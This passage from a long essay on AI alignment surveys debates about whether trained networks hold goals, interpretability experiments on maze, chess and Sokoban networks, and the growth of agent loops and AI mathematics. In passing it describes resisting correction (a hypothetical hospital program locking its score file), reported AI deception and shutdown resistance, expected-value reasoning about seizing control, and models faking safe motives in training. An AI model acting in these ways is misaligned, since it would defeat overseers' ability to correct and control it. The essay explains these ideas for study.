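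The program also runs on a physical computer, so it has to understand that damage to the computer would stop it from making diamonds. It has to keep its goal when it reasons about its own code, and any other programs it builds have to share that goal. In an easier version of the problem, the program runs on a computer outside the world it acts on, so it doesn't have to reason about itself. Ontology identification then seems to be the main remaining difficulty.

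Soares says people sometimes respond to the puzzle by suggesting training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. But such an AI might also care about glittering objects or about solving the puzzles that led to diamonds in training, and it might stop caring about diamonds once it resolved the conflicts between these interests. Even if it did make some diamonds, its developers would not have learned how to make a system cleanly pursue one chosen objective.

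But the puzzle sets a much higher standard than most uses of AI require. A company that wants diamonds for drill bits has no use for a machine that converts every available carbon atom into diamond. Failure to solve the puzzle therefore doesn't show that developers can't make a system that does what they need.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposed a more direct way to aim a trained system in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. If its tools became good enough, developers could take three steps:

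1. Find the network's internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the part of the network that searches for ways to reach goals.
3. Rewire the search so that it pursues that concept.

The proposal assumes that the network has a concept matching a suitable target. Wentworth expects this if some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which is roughly the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. The proposal also assumes that the network has learned a general-purpose search that can pursue different targets. This is a stronger requirement than the one in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, where the whole training process is retargetable.

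If both assumptions hold, developers can set the network's objective directly, which removes the inner alignment problem, but they still have to choose the target. Wentworth thought they would probably have to express it in the network's own concepts, and to repeat the procedure during training before a badly aimed search became capable. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". He did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

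Wentworth suggested that if either assumption fails, the system might not be very dangerous, for example because dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search. But Demski had pointed out in 2019 that a system without visible search might still pursue the wrong thing and cause severe harm. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that a network's concepts could be very fuzzy even if they correspond to things people care about. A concept of the user's intention might work well for ordinary requests but be unclear when applied to a ten-year plan.

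A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that a network's choice of plan would depend mainly on search. A network that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and the result would then depend mostly on how it generates them. Suppose the hospital's network has learned to propose only plans that use the theatres more heavily. If an engineer retargets its search to reduce overtime, the network will choose whichever of those plans requires the least overtime and never consider closing the evening clinics.

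Wentworth replied that many of the shortcuts that make a search efficient depend on the surroundings, not the goal. A*, a standard search algorithm, finds a route through a maze by first exploring the paths with the shortest estimated total length. It can estimate the remaining distance as a straight line, ignoring the walls. This method works for any destination in the maze, so the search remains efficient when its target changes.

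Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could pursue a different aim, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its rules for recognising winning moves would be little help and its table of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted AI might therefore be much less capable than one trained for its goal from the start. Someone else replied that a retargeted AI might still be good enough if developers retargeted all the relevant systems, so that none had the advantage of that training. The commenter who raised Stockfish thought the gap could matter even under moderate competition.

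Wentworth thought that engineers with perfect tools could even retarget a human brain. He listed tasks one person he knew had taken on in recent years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Anyone who can do all of these must have some general ability to search for ways to reach a goal. The person reuses that ability for each smaller problem, so Wentworth would change only the outermost goal and let the search produce the subgoals. He admitted that most people act mostly from habit, and that someone with a single fixed target would be very unlike a normal human.

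The original sceptic accepted that a trained system could have this structure but still expected search to play a smaller part. *Searching for Goals* found that a small trained agent had some reflexes that were at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-range reasoning.

### Values as many influences

Turner and Pope doubt that a system needs a single target. They helped develop shard theory, which describes values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. Turner gives the example of wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. In a 2023 episode of Filan's podcast, AXRP, he and Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly maximise one quantity or be more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

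In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner used the theory to imagine how fairly ordinary training could produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. In this scenario, developers begin with a network that has already learned about the world, including diamonds, by predicting data and imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects that they put in a diamond's place. Turner expects the easiest change to the weights to make the network approach objects that activate its existing concept of a diamond.

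The developers then set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. This strengthens the network's tendency to seek diamonds in many contexts, though it also acquires weaker tendencies to play games, earn approval and seek power. Eventually it understands its own training and predicts that it would make fewer diamonds if it stopped valuing them, so it prevents that change. Its different tendencies settle into a stable utility function that gives diamonds heavy weight. By this point the AI has killed everyone, which Turner allows in the scenario because he is testing only whether developers could give it the goal they intended.

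The story avoids part of the problem of defining a diamond. Nobody has to specify how pure a diamond must be, because the AI steers towards typical examples of a concept it already has. Turner did not claim to have solved the original puzzle. He thought a system that ended up maximising a single quantity such as diamonds would be extremely hard to build and a poor first goal for research.

In both Turner's story and Soares's account, early AI contains many influences, which reflection may later bring together. They differ on whether developers could predict the result. Turner is optimistic because he expects a strong interest in diamonds to weigh against any plan that would lead to fewer diamonds. This is a good argument if that interest is active when the AI decides how to change itself. But the AI's other influences would also weigh against changes that weakened them, and a tendency to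 seek power might be more active during long-term planning than an interest that formed when diamonds were in plain view.

Turner listed several of these difficulties as open questions. Developers would have to ensure that the AI formed the right concept and the right influence, and that other influences did not later remove its interest in diamonds. He also asked what "being near diamonds" would mean to an AI that had thought it was a robot and then discovered it was running on servers in many places.

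### Directable, obedient, correctable and good

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko complained that people use "alignment" for two things. He defined aimability as creating AI that does what its developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft means deciding which goals for AI would lead to the best outcomes. He compared aimability to designing a car's engine and goalcraft to deciding where to drive. In his informal polls on Twitter, people were about evenly split over which of the two "alignment" meant.

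Even an aimable system may not obey orders or accept correction. If developers permanently aim a hospital program at making the waiting list as short as possible, they have directed it, but it may still ignore a manager who later asks for less overtime, and lock the file that defines its score when she tries to change it. Another program might do whatever the manager says, including striking patients off the list, so it would be obedient but not good. A badly trained network might be correctable, accepting every shutdown and every round of retraining, even if nobody could make it pursue anything reliably. A network could also run the hospital well by luck, although its developers had no way to direct it.

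Roko thought that researchers could study aimability and goalcraft mostly independently, because methods of aiming depend little on the goal. This may not be true of every method. If Wentworth's guess is right, retargeting would work better for a user's intentions than for human values, so the available methods would limit the choice of goals. Roko also worried that researchers would concentrate on aimability because progress there is easy to measure, and leave unscrupulous people to choose the goals of the most powerful systems. Success at aiming AI would make this worry more serious, because those people could use the same methods.

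### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Carlsmith's summary of one of its central arguments, current training methods will give AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training, but that will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of these many drives will probably be open-ended, meaning that the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

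Carlsmith responded in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He doubts that the motives will be as strange as the book suggests. Natural selection could not make people care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so later training can build on them. Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes honest motives more likely, though a model can understand honesty without being honest.

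He also argues that people who treat strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easier. When he wrote, he had seen AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown, but not in pursuit of especially alien long-term goals, and he warned that this could change quickly. He still thinks the motives of AI built with current methods may well turn out to be strange.

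Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives may be safe enough. An AI that takes control of the world and permanently reshapes it would need almost exactly the right values. He thinks developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to escape human control, at least in the situations it meets. He compares this to image-recognition software, which can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in its training.

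Carlsmith also points out that one open-ended drive is not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The attempt has to be worth more to the AI than its best alternative, after counting the risk of failure and any aversion to the act itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that seizing the hospital's computers would be worth 10 points more to an AI than doing its job, while a failed attempt would be worth 40 points less. With a 60% chance of success, the average is

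0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10

so the AI does its job. With a 99% chance the average becomes 9.5, and the attempt is worthwhile. An aversion to disobedience worth 12 points would reduce that to −2.5. Carlsmith thinks the book wrongly assumes that a takeover will be almost free for the AI, especially for the moderately capable systems that he hopes will help with safety research.

The aversion he means applies to actions, not to long-term results. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. Similarly, an AI could ask whether each action follows its instructions, instead of trying to maximise instruction-following over time. It would then accept an order to shut down, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. It would therefore lack the connected hospital program's reason for locking its file. It could still plan for a distant result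 when its instructions required it.

Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will tend to act as if they maximise one consistent utility function, because otherwise others could exploit them. For instance, a series of trades could leave them with the same goods but less money. Carlsmith is sceptical that such arguments apply to real systems. An agent that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at each moment, even if those preferences change from one moment to the next. This inconsistency might also do the agent too little harm to matter much.

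Carlsmith takes a more practical problem seriously. If an AI strongly pursues a long-term goal, any rule against seeking power will get in its way, and it may find a harmful route that the rule does not cover. In the example with a 99% chance of success, seizing the computers would again be worth 9.5 points if the AI found an equally promising way to do it that did not count as disobedience. This problem is worse if the AI has strange motives, because people will find it harder to predict which actions its aversion covers. Carlsmith's argument also does not rule out an AI that only pretends to have safe motives during training.

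Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI that has strange motives and is smarter than people to turn down opportunities for power. If developers have to take that risk with early systems, he wants them to quickly reach a point where they no longer need to.

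## What experiments have found about goals and planning inside trained networks, from 2021

Researchers can partly determine whether training leaves a network with one goal or a mix of influences by looking inside trained networks. Most of their experiments use small networks that play simple games, because it is fairly clear what would count as a goal or a plan in a game.

### Skilled at the wrong thing

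Hubinger and colleagues imagined a network that sought red objects instead of doors. Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained real agents that made the same kind of mistake (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

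Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These remedies depend on knowing which goals the agent might confuse. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so its training never distinguished the colour from the shape. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

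Thorstad's example of the agent that kept collecting keys comes from the same experiments. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it saw did well. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

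The CoinRun network has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's predictions to improve the actor. The critic predicted high rewards near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through this wall. An actor that sought the states the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to predict reward near the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Of all the parts of the network, the critic looks most like the hospital program's line of code, but it does not affect the agent's actions after training, so editing its predictions at that stage would not redirect the agent.

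These results concern behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues stated that they had not demonstrated a learned optimiser. A few rules, such as "go right" and "jump if there is a pit", might produce the same behaviour without any search.

### Reading a network and changing it

To find out what happens inside a network, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A probe is a small, separate model that learns to predict something from these numbers. For example, a researcher might take a network that decides when a hospital's operating theatres open, record its activations on many days, and train a probe to predict from them whether it opened the theatres on the following Saturday. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With activations of 2 and 1, and weights of 1 and 2, its score for "open on Saturday"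 is 4.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. A hospital visitor might predict next week's operations from a noticeboard even if the surgeons work from a different list. If the visitor crosses out a name on the board and the operation still happens, the surgeons were not relying on the board.

Crossing out the name is a causal intervention. In a network, researchers change some activations, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the behaviour changes in the way they predicted. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

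new activations = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations, *p* is the list of the probe's weights, *h*·*p* is the probe's score and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the hospital example, the formula raises the score from 4 to 14 by changing the activations from 2 and 1 to 4 and 5.

Probing a network's activations and changing them can give very different results. One probe predicted which box the network would push next and scored 74 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. But changing the activations that this probe read had the intended effect on the network's actions only 5.5% of the time.

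Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change may break the network, so researchers compare it with random changes of similar size. An intervention can also fail because the network stores the same information elsewhere, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, intervened on one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner, who had helped to develop shard theory, supervised the work. The network controls a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top right.

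In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even among mazes where the mouse had equally far to walk. Seeing cheese nearby apparently made the mouse more likely to go to it.

Mini and colleagues found 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven were most active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these eleven channels with ones recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

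They could also steer the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 activations in that part of the network. Raising it to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This control was partial. On the direct route to a chosen square, the mouse took the right step with an average probability of about 0.65, or 0.70 if the researchers changed all eleven channels. At those rates, it would walk a ten-step route without a wrong step 1% to 3% of the time, though it could turn back after a mistake. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

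Mini and colleagues describe their finding as goal representations that engineers can retarget. But the edit seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being, not what it seeks. Similarly, a manager who entered a false waiting list into the hospital program could change its plan, but its objective would still be to shorten the list. The proposal to retarget a network's search requires changing the target itself, for instance from cheese to water.

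Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze. They recorded its activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and using both at once produced both effects. Yet adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking. If the network stored its goal in a separate slot, changes in either direction should work. Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the experiment may have altered perception more than motivation.

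### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning, whereas the maze experiments had looked for a goal. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a hand-written search through possible moves. They removed the search and tested only the network, which processes a position once, assigns a probability to each legal move, and still plays very strongly.

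The network keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes it easier to look for signs of future moves inside it. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to the square h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate two turns later, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece is moving there yet.

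Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original. Across 22,500 puzzles, they measured how much the patch reduced the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. Patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average in one of the middle layers, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

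One component of the network often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero lowered the odds of the correct move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. A probe could predict the player's second move (the third move of the puzzle, counting the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Because the probe and the interventions agree, this is good evidence that the network uses look-ahead.

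The result from Jenner and colleagues is weaker evidence of search, because they followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, keeping only those that a weaker network failed and this one solved. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice that the opponent captures, and the effects were smaller in the others.

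Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one sequence of moves, though this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where the network loses the right answer, and concluded that learned preferences can override the results of look-ahead. A network may therefore contain a planning process that does not always control what it does, in which case retargeting that process would change only some of its decisions.

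Leela's training is another reason for caution. The network learned from games in which an earlier version used explicit search, so it may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a planner.

### Plans that researchers can redraw

A network called DRC learned to play Sokoban without such a teacher. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. DRC was trained by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in world model or search, but its design lets it process each position several times before it moves.

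Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they reached a wall. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plan became more accurate.

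To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, which the network would normally solve by the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's, and repeated it with random vectors of similar size:

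| Layer changed | Player takes long route | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The levels were simple ones that the researchers had designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. Their probe for the boxes' directions predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Using the probe to change a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time if success with any of the three other directions counted. The network sometimes resisted an edit that would have pushed a box into a dead end. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

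The network sometimes walked its player in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Its plans improved faster during these walks than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early walks. Training had apparently taught the network to delay a risky push until its plan was ready.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that a probe was unnecessary. Some of the network's channels, called path channels, each directly represent movement in one direction. If the channel for "down" is active at a square, a box there will move down. Removing the stored information from the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels redirected the network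 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier probe had. For the player's own movements, the success rate rose from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2%, so the probe caused some of the earlier failures.

The network's weights extend a route one square at a time in both directions. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. When a box has two possible routes, the more active one suppresses the other. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

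Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that this network is a learned optimiser with a goal of its own. Their first study, a year earlier, had found no sign that it compares complete plans by their value, though with low confidence. The later work did find competition between routes, but it is debatable whether this meets the 2019 definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, yet the path channels do not record how long a route is. The network tends to choose the shorter route because it connects the box to its target first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

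The network therefore has no number for route length that an engineer could reverse to make it prefer long routes. Its preference for short routes comes from the way it builds plans. So does its preference for targets, because routes start from the target squares. The experiments changed where a box went, but none of them gave the network a different criterion for solving a level.

### From rhymes to unreliable answers

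In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. This is a form of planning, because the earlier words in the line have to lead to the chosen one. The plan covers only one line, and its aim, to rhyme, comes from the poem. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the paper's explanations rest on measured causal effects and hold only for the prompts studied. An analysis of a network's weights applies to every input, but nobody has produced one for a whole language model.

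A different approach is to ask whether a model's mistakes look like the pursuit of one wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The paper defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It associates bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, and compares failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents. Its title comes from a 2023 theory by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behavior less well. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

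If this holds for advanced AI, it counts against the expectation that capable systems will act as though they have one goal. But a high share of variance can be misleading. Suppose a model chooses among four hospital plans, A to D, 100 times, and only A is right. One way to calculate the error is to give the plan it chooses a 1 and the others a 0, then compare this with the correct answer:

| Choices in 100 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
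|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40 times, B 60 times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40 times, B, C and D 20 times each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90 times, B 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence, even though it makes the same mistake every time it fails. If plan B removes patients from the waiting list, this model removes them in one attempt out of ten and makes no other error. It scores higher than the model in the second row only because it fails less often. Comparisons between large and small models on this measure must therefore account for the difference in accuracy.

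Consistent mistakes aren't always evidence of a goal. A model that learned the wrong date for a treaty will repeat it without pursuing anything. A system with a single stable goal could still vary its methods, or fail unpredictably at a task too hard for it. The measure helps predict whether failures will be repetitive or erratic, but on its own it cannot show whether a network has a separate component that holds a goal or a tangle of mechanisms without one.

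### Between a goal slot and a tangle

None of these networks had a part that researchers could rewrite to give the network any goal they chose. The maze network comes closest to Soares's tangle and Turner and Pope's shards, because it has at least two competing influences and the surroundings affect which one prevails. Its tangle is small and fairly orderly, though, and the researchers could weaken one influence without retraining the network.

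The Sokoban network has an identifiable plan that can be edited and an identifiable way of making plans, but its objective is part of that method, not a separate component. This is a problem for Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search, because a network can plan well with a search that works for only one kind of target.

That may result from how these networks were trained. Sokoban always has the same aim, so training never rewarded the network for keeping its aim separate from its method. Language models receive a different task with almost every request, and a model that can switch tasks without changing its weights must represent the current one somehow. Training on many tasks might therefore produce something more like a goal slot. That slot would hold only the task the user assigned, though, and other influences, such as a tendency to seek approval, could still affect how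 the model carried it out.

The positive results carry over to larger systems better than the negative ones. The Sokoban network shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning without anyone building it in, and later findings about large models can't change that. It had only 1.29 million weights, compared with 3.5 million in the maze network and 109 million in the chess network. Greater size alone seems unlikely to make planning impossible, though it doesn't guarantee planning. However, chess and Sokoban both reward thinking ahead unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

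The failure to find a goal slot in these networks is weaker evidence that large models lack one. In all three games, researchers could match activations to squares on a board, so they knew what a route or a future move would look like. They would have no such board to use when looking for a ten-year plan for a hospital. Even in the Sokoban network, researchers could not find a description that fit 21 of the 96 channels, and a language model has far more places where a goal could be.

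## How question-answering models became systems that act, from 2022

Researchers can observe what a large language model does, but they cannot yet determine its goals by examining its internals. Since 2022 they have had far more behaviour to observe, because developers have connected these models to software and let them act. Researchers can now compare several of the older predictions about planners and agents with what has happened.

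### A short program around a model

A language model by itself only produces text. A short program can make it act by repeating four steps:

1. Give the model its task, a list of actions it can request, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Read the text that the model produces.
3. If the text requests an action, carry it out and add the result to the record.
4. Go back to the first step, unless the text contains a final answer.

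Suppose a hospital manager asks such a system to fill the slot left by a cancelled operation. The model writes a request to see this week's cancellations. The program looks them up and adds "Tuesday, 10 a.m., theatre 2" to the record. The model then requests a list of patients who could come on Tuesday, and finally a booking for one of them. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the record is its only memory of the task. The third step is Yudkowsky's "one line of outer shell command", without which the model would stop after writing its first request.

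Researchers described loops like this in 2022. In spring 2023 a free program called AutoGPT made them popular by having GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and attempt them one by one. It often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 40-step task only 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, a model in the same loop succeeds 82% of the time.

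In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a goal and then exposed it to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the record grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in the text, and this tendency was correlated with drift. Running the loop for longer therefore doesn't help by itself, and developers have had to train models for long tasks.

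Nobody can say what share of today's agency comes from the loop and what share from training, because each achieves little without the other. Even the best model can't book operations without a loop, and a weak model that has one books the wrong ones. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for a model that can already plan well over many steps, but the same line of code would have done little for GPT-3. Training has also made the claim easier to satisfy, because a company that uses a current model only for advice is often using one that its developers trained to act, with the loop left out. Gwern's forecast that the strongest systems would learn to take actions has held up well.

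### Buying more search

GPT-3 lacked the adjustable search that Yudkowsky expected of a dangerous system. It did a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and users had no reliable way to make it do more on a difficult question. Reasoning models provide a way because they write out steps before answering, and each further step adds calculation and another chance to detect a mistake.

Users can also run many attempts at once. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. This works only if something can pick out the successful attempt. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check proofs written in its formal language, but there is no such program for checking a ten-year plan for a hospital.

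OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an idea of how much work a developer can now have AI agents do on a single problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, on a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). For the harder Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 176 times as many. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens.

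Other things changed between the two efforts besides computing power. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so their attempts were not independent. OpenAI's staff gave them the Euler result, moved them from other problems, and used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A better version of the model also became available partway through. The result shows that a large search can achieve a great deal, but it doesn't show how much a user would gain just by paying for more attempts.

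Searching through more plans can raise the chance of choosing a harmful one, as it can with a quantilizer. This is less of a problem with proofs, because almost every failed proof is harmless and a developer can generate millions and discard them.

### Mathematics from general models

Ngo had predicted that AI systems would prove theorems at a superhuman level without having goals about the real world. AI systems have since produced original mathematics, but they were not the kind of system he had in mind.

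The first claims that AI models had solved open mathematical problems were unreliable. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems that experts had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

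Later results were more substantial. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten results on long-standing open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. This excludes any spending on problems the model failed to solve. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too.

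The most striking result, announced on 8 September 2026, concerns the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's agents produced a proof that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with a smooth outside force acting on it, can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI argues that this settles the problem as officially stated by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published claim is narrower than the original announcement.

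OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, which took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they wanted answered. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The ten earlier results also rest largely on OpenAI's own account.

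If these proofs hold up, Ngo was right that AI could surpass people on some very hard mathematical problems without first taking over anything. But he was imagining a network trained only on mathematics. OpenAI's agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages, and the company describes the model behind them as exceptional on its benchmarks in general. One of the commenters on Raemon's dialogue had said that such problems are isolated from the world, but the system that worked on them could do much more than mathematics. OpenAI kept the agents isolated and monitored throughout, which would be unnecessary for a program that could only write proofs. Nobody knows yet whether a pure theorem-prover would have stayed free of other goals, because developers found it more useful to build general models.

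### The attack on Hugging Face

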